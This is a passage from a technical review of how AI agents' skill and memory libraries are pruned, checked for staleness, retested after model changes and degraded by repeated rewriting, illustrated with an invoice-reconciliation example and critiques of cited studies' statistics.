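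The difference between the first and second rows is good evidence that this library helped on these tasks. The standard set-up made about 14,500 model calls per run, compared with about 10,000 for the version without skills, so extra computation may account for some of the gain. But most of the extra calls were used to judge failures, and each held-out task still got a single answer.

The case for pruning is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their results that retirement and the cap are the parts that prevent drift, but they never switched retirement off or removed the cap. Doubling the cap barely changed the average gain but made the outcome less predictable. The three runs with the doubled cap gained 0.172, 0.340 and 0.440, while the standard runs all gained between 0.303 and 0.343. Ratchet wrote at most two skills per round, so even an uncapped library could not have exceeded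 200 skills.

Only one set-up ended with a negative gain, and its library had two skills left. If that is drift, it came from having too few entries, the opposite of the problem the paper sets out to explain. The loss was 0.019, less than one task in 40 (0.025). All three runs were slightly negative, but if attempts are independent, noise alone could give their average a standard error of up to about 0.02. It would be fairer to say that hasty retirement removed the library's benefit than that it did harm. This set-up also changed both the number of trials and the passing score, so it cannot show that the small number of trials caused the result.

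The paper calls the written guide the most valuable component because removing it eliminated 43% of the gain, but removing the model that picks or declines skills eliminated 77%. This evidence suggests that an owner with limited time should work on selection first. The two filters against duplicates didn't help at this scale, and runs without them performed slightly better.

It is also unclear how strictly the 40 tasks were held out. The critic makes one call per failed attempt that used a skill. In the set-up that inserted the top search result, it made 5,740 calls, though there were only 6,000 training attempts. Either nearly all of those attempts failed, which is unlikely when about 30% of held-out attempts passed, or the critic was also called on held-out failures. If held-out attempts also count towards a skill's score, they help decide which skills are kept. Every run used the same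 40 exercises, so the small spread between runs is weak evidence of how the results would hold up on other exercises, and weaker still for invoices.

### A score that follows the difficulty of the work

The retirement score has a problem that would matter more in daily use. Suppose agents pass 42 of 100 tasks with a certain skill. Its score is

$$\frac{42 - 58}{100} = -0.16$$

so Ratchet retires it. But the agent passes only about 26% of these tasks without any skill, so the retired skill may have added 16 points. A score of −0.10 corresponds to a pass rate of 45%, and the rule applies that bar whatever the agent could do unaided.

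On easy work, the opposite mistake occurs and harmful entries stay in the library. If the agent reconciles 90% of ordinary invoices correctly without an entry and only 60% with it, the entry still scores +0.20 and stays. Zhang and colleagues call this number a contribution score, but it mostly reflects how hard the tasks are. This may not have hurt Ratchet because all its tasks were hard and new skills kept arriving, so a strict threshold made room for better ones. A library that serves both easy and hard jobs would lose its most useful entries first, because the agent opens those when the work is difficult.

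The score should compare the pass rates with and without an entry on the same kind of job. The wholesaler can measure the rate without it by withholding the entry at random from half the jobs that call for it. With 50 jobs in each half, the difference has a standard error of up to ten percentage points. This is too imprecise to rank good entries, but it will reveal an entry that lowers the pass rate by thirty points.

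### How much a hundred trials can show

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of $n$ independent scores is likely to be from its true value. For scores between −1 and 1, the error stays within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), $\varepsilon$ is 0.27 after 100 trials and 0.61 after 20. The skill with a score of −0.16 after 100 trials could therefore have a true score anywhere from −0.43 to +0.11, which means a pass rate between about 28% and 56%. The inequality is cautious, and a calculation specific to pass-or-fail results narrows the error to about 0.19. To bring Hoeffding's limit itself down to 0.10, the wholesaler would need 738 trials of one entry.

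A standard Ratchet run made 10,000 attempts at tasks, too few to give every skill 100 trials. If 73% of the attempts used a skill, that is 7,300 uses, enough for at most 73 skills to reach the 100 trials the retirement rule requires. Yet the run retired 89 skills and kept another 50. It must have retired at least 16 for some other reason, most likely to make room under the cap, and the curator may have removed them on very little evidence.

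Zhang and colleagues also offer a guarantee that the library can't push the expected pass rate far below the no-library baseline $p_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass rate}] \;\ge\; p_0 - (\tau + \varepsilon) - C\delta$$

Here $\tau = 0.10$ is the retirement threshold, $C = 50$ is the cap and $\delta = 0.001$. With their value of 0.20 for $\varepsilon$, the guaranteed floor is $p_0 - 0.35$. The baseline pass rate $p_0$ was 0.258, so the floor is about −0.09, which any system exceeds. They concede that the bound is loose but say that it rules out unbounded degradation, which is already impossible because a pass rate cannot fall below zero. The value of 0.20 also applies to scores from 0 to 1. For scores from −1 to 1, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.39 and the floor would drop to $p_0 - 0.54$.

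On easier work the floor would be above zero, but the proof fails there. It assumes that a skill scoring above the threshold can lower the pass rate from $p_0$ by only a limited amount, but the score is computed without $p_0$. If the agent completes 90% of jobs unaided and a skill lowers this to 46%, the skill's score is −0.08, so it stays in the library. If the agent uses it on every job, the pass rate is 46%, below the guaranteed 55%. The proof also treats every skill in the library as tested, but nothing limits how bad a skill with fewer than 100 trials can be. The wholesaler should not rely on this guarantee at any setting.

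### Maintenance in other systems

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) measures more directly what happens without upkeep, and describes a maintenance pass that runs between tasks. Each skill has a contract that lists its preconditions, its operation, its output, a check on the result and its known ways of failing. A graph records which skills depend on each other, which fit together and which duplicate each other. Fixed rules then merge duplicates, repair skills that often fail, add missing checks and insert converters where one skill's output doesn't fit the next one's input. They remove a rarely used skill only if the library has a duplicate of it.

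On simulated household chores with a library of 200 skills, the full system completed 79.5% of tasks. It completed 71.9% without any maintenance between tasks, and 73.2% when only retirement was turned off. With 1,000 skills, the three figures were 80.0%, 72.4% and 73.8%. Skipping maintenance lowered the completion rate by 7.6 percentage points at both sizes. If accumulated skills caused the drop, it should have been larger with the larger library.

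Song and colleagues also gave the maintained library to seven other agents, without changing the agents, and found gains of zero to 2.9 points. Agents that relied on plain search improved, as did one that repairs skills as it works, but an agent that receives the whole library as text did not. In another test, they let the library grow to 2,000 skills, up to 90% of them deliberately degraded. The score of an agent that used a language model to pick skills fell from 51.0% to 49.4%, while that of an agent that relied on search fell from 43.4% to 35.9%. This again suggests that a competent selector provides much of the benefit people expect from pruning.

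These numbers warrant some caution. The intact skills came from SkillsBench, which covers professional work, but the test covered household chores. A task counted as solved only if the planned steps matched a reference sequence exactly, and SkillOps relied partly on correct arguments from the benchmark's annotations. Damage in a real library would also be less regular than the six kinds the researchers introduced.

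Li's survey lists collapse without maintenance among the failures that recent papers report. A loss of 7.6 points is too small to call a collapse, but it is worth avoiding, especially since the maintenance pass took under a second for 2,000 skills and needed almost no model calls.

Some lessons don't need to become skills. *AutoRefine* (2026) describes a system that first chooses what form a lesson should take. A local correction becomes a rule, a procedure for the agent to follow becomes a skill, and a job that needs its own working loop goes to a subagent, a separate agent with limited tools and a defined result. For the wholesaler, "never mark an invoice as matched above €5" could be a rule that the harness always enforces, so the agent wouldn't have to find it among 120 descriptions.

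### Pruning by length

Compression, which DreamCoder and Stitch use to find entries, can also decide which ones to drop. *SCAFFOLD* applies it to agents that work on websites. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, try to make this total as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{L}) = \sum_{\sigma \in \mathcal{L}} |\sigma| \;+\; \sum_{\zeta} \min |\text{parse}(\zeta \mid \mathcal{L})|$$

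The first part is the length of all the skills $\sigma$ in the library, and the second is the length of the shortest programs that reproduce the successful trajectories $\zeta$ using those skills and basic actions. DreamCoder's formula likewise combines the length of the library with the length of the programs written with it.

Every second iteration, the system tries three kinds of change. It merges two skills if they leave the website in the same state on a sample of situations, keeping the shorter one and redirecting calls from the other. It moves a sequence that several skills share into a new skill that they all call. It also deletes skills that no successful trajectory has used in the last two iterations, unless another skill needs them. The system keeps a change only if it reduces the total and does not lower the success rate on a validation set. Separately, the system quarantines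 any skill whose recent success rate is below 60%.

The validation check matters because, as with the fifty-row limit, the tokens an entry saves don't measure how useful it is. The formula tends to favour deleting an entry that the agent uses only for the year-end statement, even if each use saves the clerk a day of work. The check would prevent this only if the validation set included a year-end statement. The wholesaler should manually exempt entries for rare, time-consuming jobs from deletion.

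SCAFFOLD solved 42.7% of the tasks on WebArena's simulated websites, compared with 31.6% for the best competing system. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of pruning, because He and colleagues also trained the model's weights on its own successes after every iteration.

Another reason to retire an entry is that the model has already learned its content. *Beyond Gain* tests a model on the content of each skill and retires the skills it has internalised. None of the retirement rules in its main comparison showed a drop in performance, while deleting every skill lowered the score by 19.1 points, with an interval from 11.3 to 27.0. Skills can still help when the model has internalised only part of their content. In one group, the model averaged 0.555 on questions about the skills' content, and the skills still improved its results. This kind of pruning becomes more useful with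 each new model, but it would never remove an entry on something as specific as the fifty-row limit of one supplier's portal.

Small libraries do not always improve results. *SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents build a library over each group of eight or nine related tasks and compares the results with those of the same agents without skills. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both wrote about one skill per group, but with their libraries Claude solved 14 more of the 166 tasks and Codex solved ten fewer. Three models that wrote around five skills per group each solved one task fewer.

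### Crediting entries that work together

All these rules score one entry at a time, while an agent often uses several. The obvious test is to remove an entry and see what changes. With $V(B)$ for the pass rate with library $B$, the contribution of entry $s$ is

$$\Delta_s = V(B) - V(B \setminus \{s\})$$

Suppose two entries both warn that the portal's export may be incomplete. The agent completes 40% of long invoices with neither entry and 60% with one or both. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a curator that scores both before deleting every entry with zero contribution will delete both, and the completion rate will drop to 40%. If the entries instead worked only as a pair, removing either would lower the rate by 20 points, so each would be credited with 20 points and the credits would add up to 40, twice the actual gain.

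The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the total more sensibly. It averages an entry's contribution over every possible set $C$ of the other entries:

$$\phi_s = \sum_{C \subseteq B \setminus \{s\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|B|-|C|-1)!}{|B|!}\,\big[V(C \cup \{s\}) - V(C)\big]$$

The two duplicate warnings get 10 points each, because each is worth 20 alone but adds nothing when the other is present. The two halves of a pair also get 10 each. An exact calculation is infeasible for a library of 50 entries, which has about $10^{15}$ subsets, so in practice one uses a sample of them.

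Qiyan Zhao, Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, measured how much individual skills contributed to an agent that answers questions about long conversations and keeps skills for managing its memory. The agent's admission test had accepted an eighth skill because the average reward rose by 0.006. When the researchers removed skills one at a time, on the same 314 questions, they found that the new skill contributed −0.005, while an older skill called `insert` contributed 0.084. Without one particular other skill in the library, `insert` contributed only 0.018. On a different set of questions it contributed −0.035, though that figure could be due to chance.

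Zhao and colleagues' own measurement can't quite establish their conclusion that the admission test kept a skill that contributes nothing. With 314 questions, it can estimate a skill's contribution only to within about ±0.04, so the new skill might be worth 0.03, five times the 0.006 margin on which the agent accepted it. Resolving a difference as small as that margin would take about 14,000 questions. Of the eight skills, only `insert` had a contribution clearly different from zero. The best-supported finding is that the agent based its decisions on differences far too small for its data to resolve.

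Zhao and colleagues prove that an admission test that uses only the pass rates before and after an addition can't determine whether the library contains a harmful entry, even with more data. Suppose the agent passes 50% of tasks with entry A alone and 60% once B is added. A is worth keeping if B alone would give 55%, but harmful if B alone would give 65%. The test measures the same rise from 50% to 60% in both cases.

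Their remedy adds sampled Shapley values to the admission decision, and they report better results on four benchmarks. For a library of ordinary size, removing one entry at a time and measuring again before considering the next is a simpler precaution that avoids the worst mistake. Entries that resemble or call each other should go through this process together, since those are the cases in which separate scores mislead.

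*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) argues that deleting a bad skill does not correct the flawed reasoning in skills the agent has already built on it. For example, if the agent used an entry with the wrong €5 rule as the model for entries on credit notes and freight bills, removing the original leaves the mistake in both. The curator would have to check for the mistake in every entry derived from the original, directly or indirectly.

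## Finding entries that have gone out of date

An entry can pass its admission test, be useful for a year and then stop helping, even though nobody has edited it. The portal's operator might rename a button, a software package might drop a function, or the wholesaler might move its agent to a new model. *Staleness* is drift in which the entry stays the same while its surroundings change.

Some stale entries are easy to catch because they stop with an error, but others keep running without one. If the wholesaler raises the threshold for sending an invoice to the clerk from €5 to €10, the old workflow will keep sending the clerk invoices that no longer need checking.

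Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Repo2Skill-Evo*, call this silent staleness. They measured how much of a skill set a single software release can invalidate, using 105 releases of 57 public code projects. The median release made 92 lines of the project's skills obsolete, and the worst made 375 obsolete. They picked releases that were likely to affect skills, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary release affects them.

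The agents then received the skills and the complete list of code changes, and had to update whatever was obsolete. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 69.7% on a measure that combines the share of stale lines it changed with the share of its changed lines that were stale. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the stale lines, but only 55.7% of the lines it changed were stale. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which files to look at raised the average score only from 32.8% to 45.0%, which means much of the difficulty was finding the right lines within a file.

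Agents don't reliably notice stale advice while they work, either. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compares old and updated versions of real skills on 80 coding tasks. Four agents took the required action more often with the updated version, by 23 percentage points on average. Agents with the old version often saw the right name in the output of their own commands, but even in those cases the updated skill raised one model's rate by 19 points. Each task tested a rule that the update had added, so some of the gain comes from new advice rather than from correcting old advice.

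### How SkillGuard checks a skill

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, describe a monitor called SkillGuard. Their starting point is that a change in the outside world matters only if a step of the skill depends on it. Imagine that the invoice agent fetches its data through the portal's programming interface, and that its skill contains these lines:

```
Install portal-client 2.3.
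Fetch the lines from /v1/invoices/{id}/lines.
Compare the field "total" with the purchase order.
Background on the redesign: portal.example/news/redesign
```

SkillGuard first collects every mention of something outside the skill. Text patterns of 15 kinds pick out web addresses, version numbers, environment variables and the like. A language model then adds assumptions that patterns miss, such as the expected format of a response, and decides whether the skill relies on each one. The result is a list of contracts like those used to admit new entries, except that these concern the skill's surroundings:

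| Type | Value | Does the skill rely on it? | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | portal-client 2.3 | Yes | 1 |
| Interface path | /v1/invoices | Yes | 2 |
| Data field | total | Yes | 3 |
| Web address | portal.example/news/redesign | No | 4 |

Next come the checks. If someone supplies a list of known changes, SkillGuard compares each change with each contract. For a contract of type $t$ with value $v$, and a change of type $t'$ whose old value was $o$, it raises an alarm when

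$$(\text{the skill relies on } v) \;\wedge\; (t \text{ is compatible with } t') \;\wedge\; (v \text{ matches } o)$$

SkillGuard normalizes punctuation and capitalization, then accepts a match on two shared words, or one if the types fit closely. If it has no list of changes, it checks the contracts against live sources, such as package registries and responses from URLs.

Now the operator moves the invoice lines to `/v2/` and takes down the news page. A monitor that probes every address would raise two alarms, including a useless one for the news page. SkillGuard has already excluded that page, so it raises only one alarm, which identifies the line to repair.

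To repair a skill, a model receives the skill, the failed contract and, where known, the old and new values. It writes two candidates, and SkillGuard keeps the first that contains the new value and not the old one. This worked in 25 of 32 cases (78%), compared with 2 of 20 when the model was told only that the skill was stale. A plain description of the change worked in 12 of 20, and Fan and colleagues found no significant difference between that and the contract. Telling the model what changed helps, and the contract is one way to do so.

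### What DriftBench measures

To test SkillGuard, Fan and colleagues built DriftBench from 49 software-engineering skills. It has 880 pairs, each with a skill and a possible change. In 174 pairs, a language model invented the change and further checks confirmed it. Another 107 use real changes from package registries and changelogs. The remaining 599 are controls, in which the skill should still work. Of these, 49 change nothing and 300 change only the formatting. The other 250 are harder because a value changes but the skill doesn't rely on it.

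SkillGuard raised no alarm on any control, which puts its true rate of false alarms on such cases below about 0.6%, or below 1.5% for the 250 hard ones alone. On the drifts, its precision (the share of alarms that were right) was 100% with all five models tested. Its recall (the share of drifts it found) was 76% with the best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, and between 24% and 62% with the others. The 76% seems to come from a small sample, because a breakdown by type for that model covers 42 drifts, of which SkillGuard found 32. Those 32 also appear to be the cases in the repair test, so it found and repaired about 60% of the 42.

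In these tests SkillGuard was given information about what had changed, which a monitor in daily use usually lacks, so the scan of the 49 real skills under live conditions is more informative. Before the scan, Fan and colleagues labelled 22 of the skills as drifted and 27 as not drifted. SkillGuard flagged 14, of which 12 were correct (86% precision), and missed ten. Reviewers later decided that the two false alarms were real drift. However, one of them was a redirected documentation page, which is close to the kind of change SkillGuard is meant to ignore, so the original count is safer.

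### Ten broken entries out of 500

For comparison, Fan and colleagues report 40% false positives for probes that check every value without contracts. That could mean that 40% of the unaffected cases triggered an alarm, or that 40% of the alarms were false. The first reading fits their usage, because they call the figure a false-positive rate and calculate that rate in the live scan as 2 of the 27 unaffected skills. The second is also true, because the probes have a precision of 60%. With a recall of 30%, both can hold only if the test contained twice as many drifts as unaffected cases. Fan and colleagues don't report how many of each there were.

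The two readings lead to very different workloads. Take a library of 500 entries in which ten break in a month, an assumed rate, since none of these studies measured one. On the first reading, the expected counts are:

| Method | Breaks found | Breaks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search for changed values | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Probes without contracts | 3 | 7 | 196 |
| SkillGuard, told what changed | 7.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
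| SkillGuard, live | 5.5 | 4.5 | 36 |

The 196 false alarms come from 40% of the 490 entries that still work. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the wholesaler would spend 33 hours a month on alarms and find three broken entries. On the second reading, the probes would raise only two false alarms along with the three correct ones.

The last row is the one to use for planning, and its results are worse than the 86% precision figure would lead you to expect. Nearly half the skills in the live scan had drifted, so even a fairly inaccurate monitor would have been right much of the time. In the last row only 2% have drifted, so with the same error rates about one alarm in eight would be correct. This estimate is rough because it rests on two false alarms among 27 skills. If both of those skills had really drifted, there would be no false alarms among the remaining 25, which is still compatible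 with a false-alarm rate as high as 13%, or 65 false alarms a month.

### What the checks cannot see

A contract can fail only if SkillGuard has written it down and classified it correctly. Fan and colleagues compared its decisions with human labels on 200 mentions and found that it had dismissed about one in six of the values that the skills relied on, so those values would never be checked. Some contracts also have no source to check against. Package registries list the current version of public software, but no registry lists the row limit of one supplier's portal or the wholesaler's €5 rule.

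The hardest case is a service that keeps the same format but changes what a field means. If the portal's `total` has always included VAT and then stops including it, the address still responds and the field still contains a number, so every contract in the table above passes. The agent then finds a large difference on every invoice and sends them all to the clerk. A change that made wrong invoices look right would be worse, because no one would complain.

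To catch this, the wholesaler needs cases with known answers, such as a few old invoices whose correct results the clerk has confirmed. The agent can process them every week through a read-only account. Fan and colleagues treat full execution as the upper limit for a monitor. It found every drift in their comparison, but only in a simulation that assumed everything could run. Old invoices won't reveal a change that applies only to new ones, so the wholesaler can also watch the results of ordinary work. If the clerk normally gets 16 of 200 invoices a week, chance alone will rarely push that above 25, so a week with 40 is worth investigating.

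Even a detected change can be hard to repair. SkillGuard found two of three changes in how a service checks a user's identity and repaired none. Updating `/v1/` to `/v2/` only requires swapping text, but a new login procedure requires new steps.

### On a schedule or at the moment of use

With scheduled checks, a broken entry stays in use until the next check. If an agent uses an entry for ten invoices a day and the entry breaks at a random moment, a weekly check will find the problem after three and a half days on average, by which time the agent will have mishandled about 35 invoices. With a monthly check, the average is about 150.

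GitHub closed this gap for the memory of Copilot, its coding assistant, by checking each entry when an agent is about to use it. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes entries that contain a fact, the reason for keeping it, and citations of the lines of code that support it. One example entry records that a version number must match in three places and cites the file and line of each. Before applying a fact, an agent is instructed to reread the cited lines in the version of the code it is working on. If they contradict the entry, the agent should store a corrected one. If they support it and the entry is useful, the agent stores it again with a new date.

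GitHub considered a separate service that would clean up the store in the background, but decided against it because of the cost and because developers work on several versions of the code at once. A fact can be true in one version and false in another, and agents would still have had to sort that out when reading. According to GitHub's documentation, the current design does delete entries that go unused for 28 days.

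In a stress test, GitHub planted false entries whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that agents caught and corrected all of them, but doesn't say how many there were. Such entries are the easiest false ones to catch. A harder test would use entries that cite a line that hasn't changed but no longer supports the fact, for example because another file now overrides it. In a separate trial, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with the memory and 83% without. That is good evidence for the memory as a whole, though it comes from the vendor and doesn't isolate the effect of the citation check.

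Checking entries only when they are used also means fewer checks. SkillGuard extracts about 22 contracts from a typical skill, so a full pass over 500 entries takes 11,000 checks, while a job that opens two entries needs 44. But faults in rarely used entries are found late. If the entry for the year-end statement broke in March, the agent won't discover it until December, on the day the statement is due. The check also has to be quick, so the agent can't test the entry by processing a set of old invoices.

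The wholesaler can therefore run the quick checks whenever the agent opens an entry, and run the known invoices and the rarely used entries on a schedule. An announced change to the portal should trigger an extra pass. The agent has to add what it learns from a failed check to the library. Song and colleagues point out that an agent can work around a defect during a task but leave the stored entry unchanged, so it encounters the same defect in the next task.

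### When the model changes

Switching to a new model affects every entry at once, because entries leave out steps that one model may take unprompted and another may not. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, gave Anthropic's published spreadsheet skill to three OpenAI models. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 59.0% to 67.5% of tasks, and that of the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini rose from 15.5% to 25.5%. GPT-5.4 mini, which is between them in ability, fell from 48.0% to 39.5%.

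In six of eight pairings of a weaker model with a benchmark, the weaker model did worse with skills that had helped the strong model than with no skill. Some of these drops could be due to chance, including GPT-5.4 mini's drop of 17 tasks out of 200. A small Qwen model's drop from 19.3% to 7.3% on 150 tasks is much harder to explain by chance. Lan and colleagues compared trajectories and found that the strong model inspected its input and verified its output without being told to. One weaker agent stopped checking once the spreadsheet had recalculated without errors, and never reopened the file to look at the cells it had edited.

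Adding the missing steps to the spreadsheet skill raised GPT-4.1 mini's score to 48.5%. GPT-5.4 mini reached 51.5%, only slightly better than with no skill. The strong model also improved, scoring 76.5% and 81.3% with the two versions written for the weaker models. Spelling out the checks is therefore a sensible precaution for any entry that more than one model will use.

Other experiments show that an entry's effect depends on which model wrote it and which model uses it. *SkillGen* (2026) reports 120 cases in which one model used a skill written by another. In 30% of them the model scored lower than it did without a skill, and in 42% it scored more than five points higher. The true share of harmful transfers is probably higher, because skills that the system had already withdrawn counted as harmless. In *OpenSkill* (2026), skills that Claude Opus 4.6 produced with two of the generation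 methods helped four weaker models, while those from a third method did worse than no skill. Learning from several models may help. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% accuracy with skills drawn from the trajectories of several models, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% with skills from any single model.

Most of the harm in these results comes from moving a skill to a weaker model, whereas an upgrade usually moves it to a stronger one. In *WikiSkill* (2026), skills written by a small Qwen model for questions about long financial documents lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised a larger one's from 42.1% to 52.9%. Still, a better model may inherit poor notes. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models, Llama and Qwen, write notes on the same invented histories and then answer questions from each other's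 notes. Qwen scored 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's. Most errors came from facts the writer had left out. When both models filled in records with fixed fields, swapping the writer made almost no difference, though Goyal and Ray had designed the fields to fit the test.

They also tested changing the embedding model, which turns text into the lists of numbers used for search. Recomputing the whole index with the newer version raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but recomputing only half raised it by just 5.0, because the two versions' numbers aren't comparable. The software gave no error because both versions produce lists of the same length. The wholesaler should therefore rebuild the entire index before switching to a new embedding model.

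Entries should be retested before the agent switches to a model that is smaller, cheaper or from another developer. The same applies if the harness starts sending easy jobs to a cheaper model, since that model will read the same entries. Moving to a stronger model in the same family carries less risk, but the entries should still be retested because the new model may no longer need some of them.

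Retesting all 500 entries is impractical, because at roughly 300 runs each it would take 150,000 runs. More realistically, the wholesaler could process about 150 past invoices three times each: with the old model and the library, with the new model and the library, and with the new model alone. If the new model does better alone, the wholesaler can switch off groups of entries to find the cause, starting with the entries the agent opens most.

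The pass rates matter as well as the difference between them. *Beyond Gain* points out that a skill may add nothing because the model no longer needs it, or because the model fails with or without it. The export lesson can be deleted if the new model handles 95% of long invoices with or without it, but needs repair if the model handles only 5% either way.

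## Revising entries without losing what they recorded

To repair an entry, the agent has to rewrite it, and a rewrite can damage the parts that were right. Suppose the invoice agent learns from a failed job that some suppliers bill freight separately, and it stores this lesson:

> Some suppliers bill freight as a separate line, and our purchase orders for them leave it out. For these suppliers, compare the totals without freight, then check the freight against the agreed rate.

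A month later, the agent merges the lesson with one about pallet deposits:

> Leave out freight and deposits when comparing totals. Check freight against the agreed rate.

After another round of tidying, one line remains:

> Compare goods only. Ignore freight and deposits.

Each version is shorter than the last and reads well. But the agent now ignores freight for every supplier and no longer checks the rate. If a supplier bills €400 for freight instead of €40, the agent marks the invoice as matched, although no past job justified this. This is *distortion*, drift in which repeated rewriting leaves an entry with claims that the evidence never supported. The portal and the suppliers have not changed, so a monitor such as SkillGuard would have nothing to detect.

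### Why rewriting loses information

Write $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ for the trajectories and $M$ for the lessons drawn from them. A model that writes the lessons in one pass works from all the evidence:

$$M = f(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n)$$

An agent that updates its lessons after every job works from the previous version and the newest trajectory:

$$M_t = f(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The model sees each trajectory only once. If the fifth update leaves out the check on freight rates, the sixth can restore it only if the sixth job happens to involve freight. A mistake in $M_{t-1}$ also tends to survive, because the model no longer has the trajectory that would expose it.

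Small losses add up over repeated rewrites. If an agent rewrites an entry after every job, and each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping a given detail, the chance that the detail survives fifty jobs is $0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$. If the agent rewrites the entry only once every ten jobs, the chance is $0.98^5 \approx 90\%$.

A model can also lose nearly everything in one step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this *context collapse* and report a case from Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that keeps its lessons in one document and has a model rewrite the whole document at each update. After 60 steps on AppWorld's everyday chores, the document was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next update cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no document. This single case study doesn't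 show how often such collapses happen.

### Correct solutions, worse results

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rewriting does harm even when all the evidence is correct. The tasks resemble those in ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees several pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In the paper's version, each rule selects certain objects, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, and changes them in one way, such as recolouring or mirroring them. The model writes the rule as a Python function.

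The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without a library and gave the model correct solutions to turn into written lessons. In one set-up, the model drew its lessons from all 19 solutions at once. In the other, it updated them after each puzzle and went through the set ten times. GPT-5.4 then attempted the same puzzles with the lessons in its context window. It solved all 19 (18 according to an appendix) with the lessons drawn from all the solutions at once, but only ten with the lessons updated after each puzzle.

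The published figures for this result are inconsistent. According to the abstract, GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the puzzles. According to the body of the paper, its accuracy fell to 54%, and a chart puts its accuracy at 52.6%, or 10 of 19 puzzles. The body is therefore about right, and the 54% in the abstract appears to be the share of puzzles solved.

The contrast was smaller over ten repeats of the experiment. Accuracy averaged 70.0% with lessons written in one batch and 55.8% with lessons updated after each puzzle. Writing the lessons in one batch was still better, but it didn't keep accuracy at 100%. The researchers had also picked these puzzles because the model solved them, which inflated the 100% baseline.

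A larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 solved without a library in at least half of ten runs, gives a fairer baseline. Without a library, an average run solved 58.5% of them. With lessons from one round of updates, the average fell only slightly, to 55.1%, but after ten rounds it was 38.5%, 20 points below the baseline.

After the first round, the lessons made 22 of the 33 puzzles easier for GPT-5.4, but it failed the other 11 in all ten runs. It had solved each of those 11 at least five times without the lessons. To average 55.1% overall, it must have solved the 22 easier ones about 83% of the time. A wholesaler that tracks only its agent's overall pass rate could miss a rewrite that makes the agent fail on every invoice of one type.

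### What happens over hundreds of updates

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found similar declines elsewhere. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they used Agent Workflow Memory, which turns trajectories into written workflows. GPT-5.4-mini completed 64% of 50 held-out purchases with workflows from eight trajectories, but 20% with workflows from 128, the same as with no library. One workflow encouraged the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything, and removing it raised the pass rate. When the agent used raw trajectories instead of workflows, its pass rate held up much better as the number of trajectories grew.

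In another test, GPT-5-nano kept updating a good library that the much larger GPT-5.4 had written for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The library became less useful to all three models that read it. This suggests that the wholesaler shouldn't leave maintenance to the cheapest model available, but it doesn't show that good libraries decay by themselves, because the updater was much weaker than the original writer.

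Stronger models have this problem too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave four of them a coding harness called OpenCode and let them freely inspect, revise and delete their own notes. The table shows how many of 50 puzzles each model solved.

| Model | No library | Best checkpoint | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
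| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 9 |

Claude Sonnet 5 finished four puzzles above its no-library score, although according to the paper's caption every model ends at or below that score. The declines are somewhat exaggerated because they are measured from the best of several checkpoints, but the 11-puzzle drops for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are too large to dismiss for that reason. The best scores came after 32 to 128 updates, so a trial of a few weeks might end before the decline begins.

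The length of the notes doesn't explain the decline. When the researchers padded the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points.

### How correct evidence turns into bad lessons

Sometimes the model groups the wrong cases together. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues forced it to merge its examples at every step, it often combined puzzles from different families into one lesson. When it could leave examples unmerged, it eventually collected clean examples of all six families, but this took 71 steps and 568 examples. An invoice agent that has to summarise each day's work will have the same problem if one day's jobs include invoices, credit notes and freight bills.

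Even with the right grouping, the model may drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, as in the freight example. In ALFWorld, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. The researchers also ran a sequence of 15 simulated science tasks, once with one library covering every task so far and once with a fresh library for each task. The shared library gathered over-general entries about five times as fast as the fresh ones and useless entries about twenty times as fast, according to a language model that judged the entries.

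The opposite problem arises when the evidence is too narrow. After repeated updates on puzzles from one family, the model still solved exact copies of those puzzles but failed on slight variations. If all of January's invoices come from one supplier, the agent may store that supplier's column order as a rule for reading all invoices.

Distortion differs from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network trained on new tasks gets worse at old ones. The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old tasks in with the new, but in these experiments mixing made distortion worse because it gave the model more unrelated cases to merge.

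### Small edits instead of full rewrites

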